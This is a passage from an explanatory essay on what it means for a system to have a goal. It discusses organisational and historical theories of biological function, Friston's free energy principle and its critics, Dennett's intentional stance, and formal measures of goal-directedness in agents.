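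The philosophers Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez argue that any plausible solution of this kind turns the account into a version of the historical theory it was meant to replace. The hen has ovaries because her mother's ovaries worked, not because her own do. If the function of her ovaries has to explain why she has them, the explanation must appeal to what earlier ovaries did, as the selected-effect theory does.

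The past may also matter to functions within a single lifetime. The body of Ava's duplicate did not produce her heart, so at first the heart seems to fail C2. If it is enough for her body to maintain the heart, the heart will qualify within seconds, but only because of what it has just done, so its function would still depend on a history, though one of seconds rather than millions of years.

Malfunction raises a similar problem. A heart that has stopped contributes nothing to the body's present organisation. Mossio and colleagues can still call it dysfunctional, because its owner belongs to a class of systems in which hearts have the function of pumping. If shared ancestry determines the class, the account relies on history after all. If the class is instead determined by present organisation, an animal whose heart has stopped may no longer belong to it. Davies argued similarly that a heart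 that cannot pump does not belong to the type that can, and so is not a faulty member of it.

This weakens the claim that functions depend only on how a system is organised now, but it doesn't make the account circular, since a history of maintenance need not involve purposes.

### Goals that harm the organism

If an organism's only ultimate goal is to maintain itself, it is hard to see how a salmon could have the goal of swimming home to spawn, after which it usually dies, or a person the goal of smoking, which damages the lungs. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, argues that theories based on self-maintenance explain the physical basis of purpose but, in doing so, restrict what purposes can explain. Nahas proposes that an agent pursues a way of life, made up of many activities over its life cycle. This could include the salmon's last journey, but "pursues" already implies a goal, so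 the proposal would be circular as a definition of a goal.

Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, suggest that habits maintain themselves too. They compare a habit to a riverbed, which channels the water that carves it deeper. Each time someone smokes after dinner, she strengthens the connections that will make her do it again. In their view, a single habit is more like a parasite than an agent, but habits also depend on one another, forming a network that can break down or keep itself going. Maintaining this network is the agent's overall behavioural goal. The network needs a living body, but its norms differ from the body's, so a cigarette can help maintain the smoker's habits while harming her lungs.

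Barandiaran and Rama describe particular goals as temporary attractors. They reject the simpler view that any attractor is a goal, because then no system could fail and every living thing's main goal would be to die. They picture behaviour as a ball rolling on an elastic sheet. The agent corresponds to whatever shapes the sheet, rather than to the ball. The sheet changes once the ball reaches the goal.

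Goals also form part of larger goals. In one of their examples, a guest at a party wants ginger ale in a particular glass. She needs both the drink and the glass, but she can look for the drink in the fridge, a shop or a café. To be goal-directed, her behaviour has to meet three requirements:

- It must begin in relation to the goal. Someone who finds a 50-euro note on a walk was not walking in order to find it.
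- It must be able to adjust to disturbances, or change to another method if something blocks the way.
- It must end in a suitable way. After succeeding, she moves on to something else. After failing, she tries again, tries another way or gives up for a goal that fits her larger ones. A faulty washing machine that repeats its programme for ever does none of these things.

On this account, an error is a lack of coordination between an agent's actions and its goals. Barandiaran and Rama apply this to an experiment by the psychologist Jean Piaget with infants of about 8 to 12 months. An adult hides a toy in place A at least three times, and each time the infant finds it. The adult then hides it in place B while the infant watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the infant reaches for A again. The error is more likely after more trials at A, and less likely when infants are allowed to stand during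 the B trials. Barandiaran and Rama conclude that the repeated reaching has become a stable pattern that no longer fits the goal of finding the toy.

This explains how an infant can have a goal and take the wrong means to it, but the three requirements do not define a goal, because each of them mentions one. The definition has to come from the attractors, which Barandiaran and Rama say they are not trying to describe with mathematical precision. They argue that an unreachable place can still act as an attractor, as when a bird migrates to a breeding ground that climate change has ruined. That would also cover the salmon whose stream has dried up, but it is less clear how it covers the fountain of youth, which nobody had ever visited. Another difficult case is someone who wants to die, because achieving that goal would end her habits as well as her body.

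### Anticipation

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, agree that persistence alone is too permissive a criterion, since flames, hurricanes, thermostats and cells can all be stable. They define goal-directedness as maintenance biased towards staying viable. Agency, in their account, also requires anticipation, meaning that an agent's own organisation must change how the agent interacts with its surroundings in light of possible futures.

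López-Díaz and Gershenson start from the fact that a cell's parts wear out at different rates. An enzyme may complete a reaction in milliseconds and last for hours, but the cell has to replace its enzymes before too many fail. They therefore give each process in their model its own time lag. The cell's present state depends on processes that started at different times, and affects which later states it can survive. On their account, a system anticipates by using present states and traces of the past to steer what happens before a disturbance has run its course. This requires no separate predictor and no influence from the future. The bacterium's four-second memory may be a simple example, because it lets the cell change direction long before it starves.

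This could separate agents from flames, which have no such memory. It helps less in defining a goal, because López-Díaz and Gershenson define goal-directedness by viability and add anticipation only afterwards. The phrase "in the light of possible futures" is also a problem. If it means that the cell has a state about the future, the definition assumes intentionality. If it means only that the cell's present state affects what happens later, an alarm clock set for seven also anticipates the morning. López-Díaz and Gershenson can reply that the clock does not make or repair its own parts, but then self-maintenance, rather than anticipation, rules out the clock.

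## Does the free energy principle give goals to everything that persists?

The free energy principle, proposed by Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, began as a theory of the brain. It is now a claim about anything that keeps its form while energy flows through it, whether or not it makes or repairs its own parts. In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) say we can describe any such thing as performing a simple kind of Bayesian inference, which means adjusting probabilities to fit evidence. They also treat the states it tends to be found in as its goal states. If this worked as a definition, goals would follow from persistence and probability alone.

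### From persistence to inference

The argument starts with a system that random disturbances keep knocking about. A living bacterium could in principle have almost any temperature, acidity or internal chemistry, but it keeps returning to a narrow range of them. We can therefore give each state x a probability p(x), roughly the fraction of time that the system spends in it. If these probabilities have stopped changing, the system is in a steady state. The surprise of a state is

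ℑ(x) = −log₂ p(x)

Surprise here depends only on how often the system is in a state, so it doesn't require anyone to feel surprised. A state the system occupies half the time has a surprise of 1 bit, and a state it occupies a thousandth of the time has a surprise of about 10 bits.

Friston then rewrites the system's average motion in terms of surprise:

f(x) = −Γ∇ℑ(x) + Q∇ℑ(x)

∇ℑ gives the direction in which surprise rises fastest, and Γ increases with the strength of the random disturbances. The first term moves the system towards less surprising states, which stops the disturbances from scattering it. The second, called solenoidal flow, moves it among equally surprising states, much as water circles a drain. So far this only redescribes familiar forces. If Ava puts the marble and its bowl on a shaking table, the marble is most likely to be at the bottom, and the first term is the pull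 of the slope.

The next step separates the system from its surroundings with a Markov blanket. Friston sorts all the states into four groups: external, sensory, active and internal. In a bacterium, the sensory states might be those of its receptors, and the active states those of the rotating filaments that drive it. Together these two groups form the blanket, b, if

p(external, internal | b) = p(external | b) × p(internal | b)

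Someone who already knows the state of the receptors and filaments therefore learns nothing more about the chemistry inside the cell by finding out where the sugar is. The inside and outside can still be correlated, but only through the blanket.

For each state of the blanket, there is an average internal state and a probability distribution over the external states. Friston pairs the two, so that each average internal state corresponds to a distribution, q. He calls q a belief, but the word refers only to this pairing.

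Variational free energy measures how well a belief fits the state of the blanket:

F = −log₂ p(b) + Σ q(y) log₂ [ q(y) / p(y | b) ] ≥ −log₂ p(b)

where y stands for the external states. The sum is the divergence between the belief and the correct probabilities given b. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two are the same, so free energy is never less than surprise. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, explain the reason for using free energy at all, which is that a system could not work out the surprise itself without complete knowledge of its surroundings.

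### A cell with two readings

Suppose the simplified cell whose sensor is right 90% of the time climbs gradients well enough that the concentration is rising 75% of the time. The sensor then reads "rising" 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and "falling" 30% of the time. The blanket here is just the sensor, to keep the example small.

Suppose the sensor switches to "falling". Given that reading, the correct probability that the concentration is still rising is 0.075/0.3, or 25%.

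| Sensor reading | Belief that the concentration is rising | Surprise (bits) | Divergence (bits) | Free energy (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falling, belief not yet updated | 75% | 1.74 | 0.79 | 2.53 |
| Falling, belief updated | 25% | 1.74 | 0 | 1.74 |
| Rising again after a tumble | 96% | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 |

When the cell's internal state changes to match the new reading, free energy falls from 2.53 bits to 1.74. This change is what Friston means by perception. No further change to the internal state can lower free energy, because the reading itself is improbable. But the cell can tumble and swim another way, and if the sensor then reads "rising", free energy falls to 0.51 bits. Friston calls it active inference when the cell acts so that its readings become the ones it usually has.

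### Are probable states preferred states?

Friston and his co-authors introduce goals by relabeling the probable states as the preferred ones. They write of "goal states encoded by the steady-state density", where the density is the probability distribution p. On this reading, the cell in the example prefers rising concentrations because its sensor usually reads "rising".

Suppose a mutation reverses the cell's response, so that it tumbles when the concentration rises and keeps swimming when the concentration falls. If this cell's sensor reads "falling" 70% of the time, the same calculation makes falling concentrations its goal. The mutant starves, but its free energy is as low as the healthy cell's.

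A sick animal raises the same problem. A dog with untreated diabetes might have blood sugar that is far too high 95% of the time and normal the other 5%. For this dog, a high level has a surprise of 0.07 bits and a normal level 4.3 bits. If its probable states are its preferred states, it prefers high blood sugar, and a vet who injects insulin is pushing it away from its goal. The illness is bad for the dog, but we can't tell that just from how often each state occurs.

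A defender could reply that the dog is not in a steady state, because the disease will eventually kill it. But every dog eventually dies, so we would need a reason to measure the probabilities over one period rather than another. We could instead use the probabilities for dogs in general, most of which do not have diabetes. A diabetes epidemic would then change what counted as a dog's goal, though not its selected-effect functions. Restricting the sample to healthy dogs would work, but "healthy" is as hard to define here as "normal" was for Whyte.

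Friston's critics have also asked why animals do not shut themselves in a dark, quiet room, where nothing surprising would happen. The usual answer is that a dark room is very surprising for a creature that normally moves around and finds food. This is a fair answer about surprise, but it assumes the creature's normal behaviour, so it does not explain why moving around is a goal.

A better defence takes the relevant probabilities from what the dog's brain expects, not from the states the dog is actually in. When researchers use the free energy principle to build simulated agents, they write down a model of what the agent expects to sense, and its behaviour follows from that model. A dog with such a model could keep expecting normal blood sugar for the rest of its life without ever having it again, so this defence passes the failure test. However, the goal now comes from the content of the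 model, which needs its own explanation. In a simulation, the researcher supplied that content.

A version of the principle that applies to whole paths rather than states helps account for some other goals. According to *On Bayesian mechanics*, this version does not require a steady state. A salmon that spawns once spends very little of its life spawning, so spawning is a surprising state for it. But a path that ends in its home stream may be the most probable one for a salmon that survives to adulthood. The dog's most probable path without treatment, though, ends with an early death.

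### Do the derivations hold?

Even the claim that persistent things behave as if they made inferences depends on difficult mathematics. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) found that several steps in Friston's 2013 version of the argument do not follow.

One mistake concerned the Markov blanket, which Friston's papers had defined in two ways. One definition requires that the internal and external states do not directly influence each other. The other requires that they are statistically independent given the blanket, as in the formula above. Biehl and colleagues showed that neither definition implies the other. In one of their examples, four variables are connected in a loop, and the internal and external variables do not directly influence each other. These two variables still have a correlation of about 0.15 given the blanket,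 because past disturbances have spread round the loop and affected both.

They also found systems that met both definitions but whose motion did not follow the free energy of any belief of the required kind. Where a suitable belief did exist, it could be arbitrarily far from the correct probabilities. Friston had argued that the divergence between the two had to be zero because its gradient was zero, but a function can have a zero gradient at any value.

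Friston and colleagues answered that some of these observations were correct but that none undermined the principle. They conceded that the early papers had not stated one of its conditions, which is that the blanket must arise from a pattern of influences in which external states do not directly affect internal or active states. They also treated the remaining divergence as the difference between exact and approximate inference. But without a limit on that divergence, a system could count as inferring the state of its surroundings while being almost completely wrong about them.

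In newer versions of the theory, beliefs belong to the most probable internal state given the blanket. Biehl and colleagues say that their main objections do not apply to these versions, but they still doubt that the beliefs are really inside the system. The most probable internal state is calculated from the blanket, so it can't contain any information about the outside that the blanket lacks, and the actual internal state may be quite different from it. Their criticisms also do not apply to simulations in which a researcher assumes that an agent minimises free energy.

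Aguilera and colleagues then asked how many systems meet the conditions of the newer versions. They chose the simplest suitable systems they could find, in which the variables influence one another weakly and in direct proportion to their values. Few of these had an exact Markov blanket. The derivation also requires that no solenoidal flow connect the four groups of states, and this was even more restrictive. Removing this flow requires matching each influence between two groups with an equal one in the opposite direction, and eliminating some influences altogether. The sensory states can then no longer act directly on the internal states, and the active states can no longer act directly on the outside world, which is a strange restriction for a theory of perception and action.

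Aguilera and colleagues' other result matters more for goals. The derivation uses the system's average motion for a given state of the blanket, taken over many possible histories. In their example, two variables spiral in towards zero, but the average calculated this way points away from zero. A goal has to explain what a particular dog is doing now, and such an average may not explain that. They compare relying on the average to saying that organisms maximise their fitness on average, which predicts little about any one organism.

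Supporters of the principle dispute how much of this applies. *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) calls the demand for no solenoidal coupling "not completely faithful" to the principle. Friston and colleagues had already allowed such coupling between internal and active states, and between external and sensory ones, although Aguilera and colleagues say that similar problems arise under this weaker condition. *Bayesian mechanics for stationary processes* proves the more modest result that, for a class of systems, the *expected* action given what the system senses minimises free energy. In its six-variable simulation, the system started in an improbable sensory state, and solenoidal flow at first drove its actions away from the best one.

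### Is a Markov blanket a physical boundary?

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in the 1980s to simplify statistical models. The blanket of a variable is the set of other variables we need to know to predict it as well as possible, so we can ignore the rest.

In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), Jelle Bruineberg and three colleagues argued that Friston and his followers had come to treat this modelling tool as a physical boundary. They called the original tool a "Pearl blanket" and the physical boundary a "Friston blanket", and argued that the mathematics of Pearl blankets does not show that Friston blankets exist.

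If the blanket determines which system has a goal, then whoever chooses the variables helps determine it too. Suppose Ava models a cold morning as a chain of causes: the outdoor temperature affects the room temperature, which moves the strip in the thermostat, which starts the boiler. The strip's blanket consists of the room temperature and the boiler. If Ava leaves the room temperature out of her model, the blanket becomes the outdoor temperature and the boiler. The thermostat's boundary has then moved outdoors, although nothing in the flat has changed.

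Flames and organisms add a further difficulty because their matter is constantly replaced, so no fixed set of molecules forms their edge. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) attributes many such criticisms to an earlier focus on static blankets and proposes looking for blankets that can move. This is a reasonable way to track a flame, but finding the flame's edge also brings it within the scope of the principle. If a flame's probable states are its goals, then burning is one of its goals.

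In 2021 Vicente Raja and colleagues argued that the principle applies only to systems with Markov blankets and that some interesting systems have none. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) accepts the logic but denies that such systems lack blankets, because the chance of finding a blanket between parts of a system approaches certainty as the number of variables grows. These are "soft" blankets, which let some influence through. This reply also defends the generality of the principle but gives up the exclusion test, because if almost every large system has a blanket somewhere, having one does not distinguish a dog from a sand dune.

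The principle does not quite cover everything. *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning* says that nobody has established a comparable description for some open systems, including certain chemical mixtures that react as they spread. But these gaps do not separate things with goals from things without them.

### Stones and strange things

Friston and several co-authors have since drawn distinctions among the things that the principle describes. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022), which appeared in a journal in 2023, calls any such thing a particle, whatever its size, and sorts particles in three ways:

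- Inert particles have no active states, while active particles do. A stone is a natural example of an inert one.
- Random fluctuations affect the states of dissipative particles but not those of conservative ones. In a body as large as a planet, the fluctuations of its molecules practically cancel out.
- In an ordinary particle, the active states can influence the internal states directly. In a strange particle they can't, so its own actions are hidden from its internal states, just as the outside world is.

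We can describe a strange particle as inferring what it is doing from what it senses. Its beliefs then include its own actions, so it behaves as if it had plans and chose between them. Only strange particles appear to be agents in this way, so the stone has no plans, even if we can describe it as persisting in its probable states.

This improves on giving goals to everything that persists, and it uses no purposive terms, because it depends only on which states influence which. But it may still give goals to too many things. If we count the boiler as the active part of a thermostat, the boiler affects the metal strip only by warming the air, so the thermostat seems to have the structure of a strange particle. The division also doesn't change where the goal comes from. The particle's most likely paths are still the "preferred" ones, and the sick dog's most likely path is the same whether or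 not the dog is strange.

Friston doesn't claim that particles want anything. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) describes the principle as "(almost) tautological" and compares it to the principle of least action. *Forced Friends* argues that the analogy is only formal, since the two principles do not apply to the same systems. The comparison is still useful, because the principle of least action seems to give a particle a destination but doesn't.

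The argument has continued over what "as if" means. In a 2025 book, the philosopher Michael Kirchhoff held that the brain performs inference only in an idealised model of it. Friston, in *The Physics of ‘As If’*, replies that the description can be exact at a suitable scale, just as astronomers can treat the moon as a sphere and still get its orbit exactly right. He says that the mathematical equivalence between the brain's dynamics and inference "licences a teleological or functionalist interpretation". But even if the equivalence is exact, we can't use it to determine which systems are really pursuing something, because it lets us describe the same behaviour either as the pursuit of a goal or as a drift towards probable states.

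In 2026 López-Díaz and Gershenson made a similar objection to using free energy to define agency. They point out that pendulums, power grids, candles and organisms may all have descriptions in terms of probable states, and that those descriptions do not show which of these systems produce their own boundaries. They keep Markov blankets and active inference as tools for modelling an organism once a biologist has identified it on other grounds.

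## Is a goal a fact about the system or about how it is described?

Daniel Dennett would choose whichever of the two descriptions allowed by Friston's equations better predicts the behaviour. On his view, being predictable in the right way is all there is to having a goal.

### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as its designer intended, as Ava does when she sets an alarm clock without knowing how it works. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. If we know that Ava needs her keys and believes they are in the kitchen, we can predict, without knowing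 anything about her brain, that she will go there.

For Dennett, to have beliefs and desires is to be "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance. This definition alone would include a lectern, because we can predict that it will stay put by supposing that it wants to. McGregor and Chrisley (2020) explain in *The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology* that Dennett excludes the lectern by also requiring that we need the intentional stance to make our predictions. We don't need it for a lectern, because we can predict what a lectern will do at least as well from the physical stance.

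Whether we need to attribute goals to a system to predict what it will do depends on how clever we are. Dennett imagines a Martian who can predict everything people do from physics alone. Mrs Gardner learns by telephone that her husband will be home within the hour, with his boss and a bottle of wine. A human who overhears the call predicts that a car will soon stop outside and that two people will get out with a bottle. The Martian must calculate a vast number of movements to make the same prediction, including the car's braking at a junction five miles away. Dennett argues that the human's success would look like magic to the Martian, who has missed a pattern that is really there.

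McGregor and Chrisley reply that this Martian would be just as amazed by someone who watches a rock roll down a rugged slope and predicts that it will cross a line halfway down. That person needs to know only that nothing on the slope could stop the rock, whereas the Martian has to calculate every bounce. The Martian has missed a pattern here too, but nobody would say the rock has beliefs.

### Does somebody have to take the stance?

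Anyone who treats something as an agent in order to predict it already has beliefs and a goal. So if Ava had goals only because someone took the intentional stance towards her, we would face the same regress as with Samengo's observer.

The American philosopher John Searle avoids the regress by distinguishing intrinsic features from observer-relative ones. A chair's mass is intrinsic, but its being a chair is observer-relative, because it depends on people using it or regarding it as one. When Ava says her lawn is thirsty, she is speaking as if the lawn wanted water. According to Searle, her own thirst is directed at water whatever anyone says about her. Observer-relative features depend on observers' attitudes, so those attitudes cannot all be observer-relative themselves.

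This is a good reason not to make every goal depend on an actual observer, but it doesn't explain how Ava's thirst comes to be directed at water. Searle holds that brains produce intrinsic intentionality as stomachs produce digestion, but he doesn't define this intentionality in non-intentional terms.

Dennett can also stop the regress, because his definition requires only that a system be predictable, not that anyone predict it. He developed this point in *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991), which compares beliefs to centres of gravity. A chair's centre of gravity is not one of its parts and may lie in the empty space under the seat, but it helps explain when the chair will tip over.

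Dennett's test for a real pattern is whether it permits compression. He printed 900 dots in rows of alternating black and white blocks and added different amounts of random noise. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If each dot has a 1% chance of being the wrong colour, we can describe the blocks and then list the exceptions in as few as about 73 bits on average. At 25% noise the exceptions take about 730 bits, so there is still a pattern. At 50% they take all 900, and the pattern has gone. Whether a shorter description exists does not depend on anybody finding it. McAllister adds that Dennett also required projectability, meaning that the pattern must hold for new cases.

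This answers the regress objection, since compression does not require an observer with goals of its own. Dennett's view is also more realist than one he sketches elsewhere, which, like Quine's, allows talk of beliefs and desires only for practical purposes. Fodor and Lepore quote that sketch in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*

But compressibility alone does not define a goal. Planetary orbits and Dennett's blocks of dots are highly compressible. We also need to know what makes a short description *intentional*, and Dennett's account of that mentions beliefs, desires and rationality. McGregor and Chrisley call this account circular because Dennett explains the intentional stance in terms of belief and then belief in terms of the stance.

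Compression also does not always settle which goal a system has. Dennett accepts that two people may find different patterns in the same behaviour, each treating different parts of it as noise, and that there may be no further fact about which of them is right. This could be true of the two explanations of Scheffler's crouching cat, that it is waiting for a mouse or that it is waiting for a bird.

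### The blob and the ball

McGregor and Chrisley try to avoid the circularity by starting from physics. They imagine a scientist who has no concepts of belief or goal, and ask whether she would have reason to invent something like them.

She watches a ball roll down a rugged surface and drop through one of two chutes 10 centimetres apart. The ball always drops within five seconds. On the floor below is a strange blob, one centimetre across, that never exceeds a certain speed. In over 90% of trials, the blob is under the correct chute by the time the ball drops. She can see where the blob starts and finishes, but not its route.

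She now wants to predict where the blob will be after three seconds. If its top speed is two centimetres a second and it will be under the left chute at five seconds, it can be at most four centimetres from there at three seconds. The line midway between the chutes is five centimetres away, so the blob must already be on the left. The scientist has predicted an earlier event from a later one by using her record of how such trials end and a limit on the blob's speed, without any influence travelling backwards in time.

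In principle, she could predict the blob's movements from the way the ball starts. But because the surface is so rugged, the starting conditions that send the ball left form a long list with no obvious pattern. "The blob goes where the ball will fall" is much shorter. If the ball fell on whichever side it started, the mechanical description would be just as short, and she would not need to mention the outcome.

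So far the blob could simply be attracted to the ball, as if by magnetism. McGregor and Chrisley therefore add a second experiment. After the ball has started towards the left chute, a lead-lined box closes around the surface. The scientist then switches on a magnetic field inside the box, which sends the ball to the right. The apparatus is in a vacuum, so anything inside the box is unlikely to affect the blob. If nothing does, the blob must move as it would have without the field, and the scientist should expect it to go left.

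To make this prediction, she asks what behaviour would have put the blob under the ball if conditions had been normal. McGregor and Chrisley compare the normal conditions to a belief and being under the ball to a goal. The prediction then has the same form as an everyday explanation: the blob does what would achieve its goal if its belief were true. It also passes the failure test, because the blob ends up in the wrong place.

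This shows that physical reasoning can lead to something much like belief and desire. But the conditions may also cover things that have neither. Suppose a marble is rolling down a rugged slope that reliably leads to a cup, and somebody takes the cup away. The marble keeps rolling as if the cup were still there. The outcome explains its path, and the cup's removal can't affect it in time, so under these conditions the marble seems to have a goal and a false belief.

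McGregor and Chrisley can exclude the marble only if reasoning from the outcome is not the most practical way to predict its path. Which method is most practical depends on who is predicting, and they describe their scientist as having beliefs of her own. They say they are not trying to resolve the regress this creates, and they do not claim that their argument shows that the blob itself has beliefs or goals.

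### Agent or device?

A program that compares predictions could replace the scientist. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two hypotheses about a system. If it is a device, a rule links its inputs directly to its outputs. If it is an agent, its outputs tend to maximise some utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Neither definition mentions desire. With equal starting probabilities, Bayes' rule gives

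P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the probability of the behaviour under the agent hypothesis and M_d is its probability under the device hypothesis. Each averages over many possible agents or devices, including ones that sometimes make mistakes.

They tested this with a triangle moving round a grid that contained walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device hypothesis, each move depended on the previous move and what was directly in front of the triangle. Under the agent hypothesis, the triangle's goal was to reach one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, its path was more than 200 million times as probable under the device hypothesis as under the agent hypothesis. When it went straight to a balloon, its path was about 940 times as probable under the agent hypothesis. The triangle still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach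 a balloon 36 steps away, so its behaviour did not have to be perfect.

A triangle that followed the walls was classified as a device because a simple rule, "turn when there is a wall in front", predicts the same path as a desire to avoid walls. Orseau and colleagues treat a falling stone similarly, since Newton's laws explain why it follows a parabola and a desire to reach the ground does not. They consider the thermostat a borderline case because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

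The result depends on which hypotheses the program considers. In this experiment, the program considered only the balloons as possible goals, so it might have classified a triangle that was trying to reach an empty corner as a device. Similarly, on one path where the triangle appeared to head for one balloon and then another, the agent hypothesis did much better than the device hypothesis if it allowed changes of goal, and much worse if it did not.

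Letting a device be any computer program would not remove the choice. Such a program could contain a complete agent, including its goal and planning method. Describing an agent as a device would then lengthen the description by at most the length of the planning program. Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability that a system is an agent is subjective, because the starting probabilities can depend on what the observer knows and can calculate.

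### Measuring a mouse's interest in cheese

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between agent and device with a score. A system is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by supposing that it optimises that function. In bits, the score is

MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ Σ_D ( log₂ π̂(D | Pa_D) − log₂ (1/|D|) ) ], over every π̂ in Π_U

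Here U is the utility function, π is the system's actual behaviour, E_π is an average over that behaviour, D is a decision, |D| is the number of options, and Pa_D is whatever can influence the decision. Π_U is the set of predictions that U supports. For each level of success at U, it contains the most random behaviour that achieves that level, which keeps other assumptions to a minimum. The formula picks the best of these predictions and measures how much better it predicts the system's behaviour than random guessing does.

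Suppose a mouse has cheese to its left or right, with equal probability, and goes towards it 80% of the time. Its utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't, so its expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The most random behaviour with that expected utility is to go towards the cheese 80% of the time on either side. The average log probability of the mouse's choices under this prediction is

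0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ −0.72

A random guess scores log₂ ½ = −1. The difference is 0.28 bits, or 0.19 in the natural units that MacDermott and colleagues use.

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Expected utility | Goal-directedness (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0% | −1 | 1 |

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the top score, because you can predict its movements perfectly from where the cheese is. MacDermott and colleagues point out that we could make the score negative for any system that does worse than chance.

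They also prove a theorem that bears on the bacterium. If a system affects a later outcome only through an earlier one, and the two outcomes meet certain statistical conditions, the system scores at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later one. A cell's swimming affects how much food it gets only through the concentration it reaches, so under those conditions the cell's score for high concentration is never lower than its score for food. In a dish that contains only useless sugar, its score for food is zero. This favours concentration as the goal, though the two scores can be equal when the sugar is nutritious.

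### No cheese, a black hole and two mice

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their objections to MacDermott and colleagues are much stronger than others.

If there is no cheese, every strategy is equally good, so a mouse that wanders at random is behaving optimally. Rajcic and Søgaard worry that this makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence. But MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system scores zero whenever it cannot affect the utility. Rajcic and Søgaard note that zero is also the highest possible score in this case, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. That is true, but only in the sense that none of them provides any evidence of a goal.

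The no-cheese case is a different problem for the measure, because a mouse that searches hard for cheese somebody has taken away will still score zero for getting cheese. Ponce de Leon would also score zero for reaching the fountain of youth. The measure does not pass the failure test in these cases because it includes nothing like the false belief in McGregor and Chrisley's second experiment. MacDermott and colleagues could reply that a low score shows only a lack of evidence, since they say that the measure can miss a system's goal.

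Replacing the mouse with a stone causes no difficulty. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the theorem may cover it, and a stone with only one option can't score above zero anyway. They are less sure about a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. The score is still zero in that case, because all behaviours have the same expected utility, so the most random behaviour is a pure guess. The theorem's proof relies on this equality, although its wording might not apply, since a causal diagram might still have an arrow from the mouse's choice to its fate.

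Their objection about how finely we describe the goal is much harder to answer. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, something to eat now or something to keep for later. The theorems do not determine which description is correct. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends heavily on which variables we choose and how finely we divide them. If we allow a broad enough set of utility functions, every system that behaves in a fixed way gets the top score for goals about its own actions.

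One of their experiments shows how this can give the wrong goal. They built simulated agents to reach a target region, one to four squares long, at the edge of a grid. When they enlarged the region from one square to three, the agent's score for reaching it fell from 37.8 to 16.8 in natural units, but the score for the best-fitting utility function they found stayed between about 32 and 35. The agent headed for the nearest part of the region, so a narrower goal than the one they gave it predicted its path better.

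In Rajcic and Søgaard's last example, two mice can respond to each other. If one moves away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell, and the other's best move depends on which. The causal diagram then contains a loop, which the measure does not allow. Methods from game theory can handle some loops, but the calculations grow exponentially and require assumptions about whether the mice are cooperating.

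We could treat one mouse's habits as part of the other's surroundings, but then the score might change as soon as those habits did. This seriously limits what researchers can calculate, but it does not show that the mice have no goals.

Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether a system's goal can be identified by looking inside it, which might seem more objective. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. This suggests that many different internal arrangements can serve the same goal, but another method might still detect a difference between networks trained on different tasks.

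### Relative or arbitrary?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, generalise the worry about choosing variables. They start from Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of an agent, which they divide into four conditions, and argue that each of these depends on a "reference frame":

- An agent needs a boundary, but someone using a stick could end at her hand or at the tip of the stick. Markov blankets are one way to draw the line.
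- An agent must be the source of its actions, but whether a causal model contains such a source can depend on which variables the model includes.
- An agent must have a goal, but we can describe any system as having one. A rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.
- An agent must adapt, but a fixed rule that gives different responses to different inputs is adaptive only if we count those differences as adaptation.

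Abel and colleagues conclude that whether something is an agent depends on "arbitrary commitments". They give good reasons to think that agency is relative, but something can be relative without being arbitrary. A train's velocity, for example, depends on the reference frame, but nobody can choose a frame and then give the train whatever velocity they like. Suppose two trains travel in the same direction at 30 and 50 metres a second, measured from the track. Measured from a third train travelling the same way at 40, their velocities are −10 and 10. Subtracting 40 converts the first pair into the second, and in both frames the second train gains 20 metres on the first every second.

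Goal-directedness has some of these features. Once we specify the variables, the surroundings and the utility function, the mouse has a definite score, whether or not anyone calculates it. Doubling every utility leaves the score unchanged, and the theorem about earlier and later outcomes limits how the score can vary between descriptions. But there is no general rule for converting a result from one frame to another, and nobody has shown which facts about goals are the same in every frame. Abel and colleagues have not yet defined a frame mathematically, so the comparison with velocity is only partial.

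Some frames are better than others. Saying that a rock wants to convince people it is a rock adds nothing to what physics predicts about it. Abel and colleagues suggest that researchers might choose between frames by how well they predict or explain. A mouse's anatomy also narrows the choice, because what the mouse can smell and which muscles it can move are physical facts.

The hardest choice is which outcomes to consider as possible goals. We can't determine from the mouse's anatomy whether the candidate should be this piece of cheese or food in general, and both may predict its behaviour equally well. MacDermott and colleagues hope to apply their measure to utility functions that depend on a neural network's internal states. The candidate goals would then come partly from the system itself, but we would still have to explain why an internal state is about cheese.
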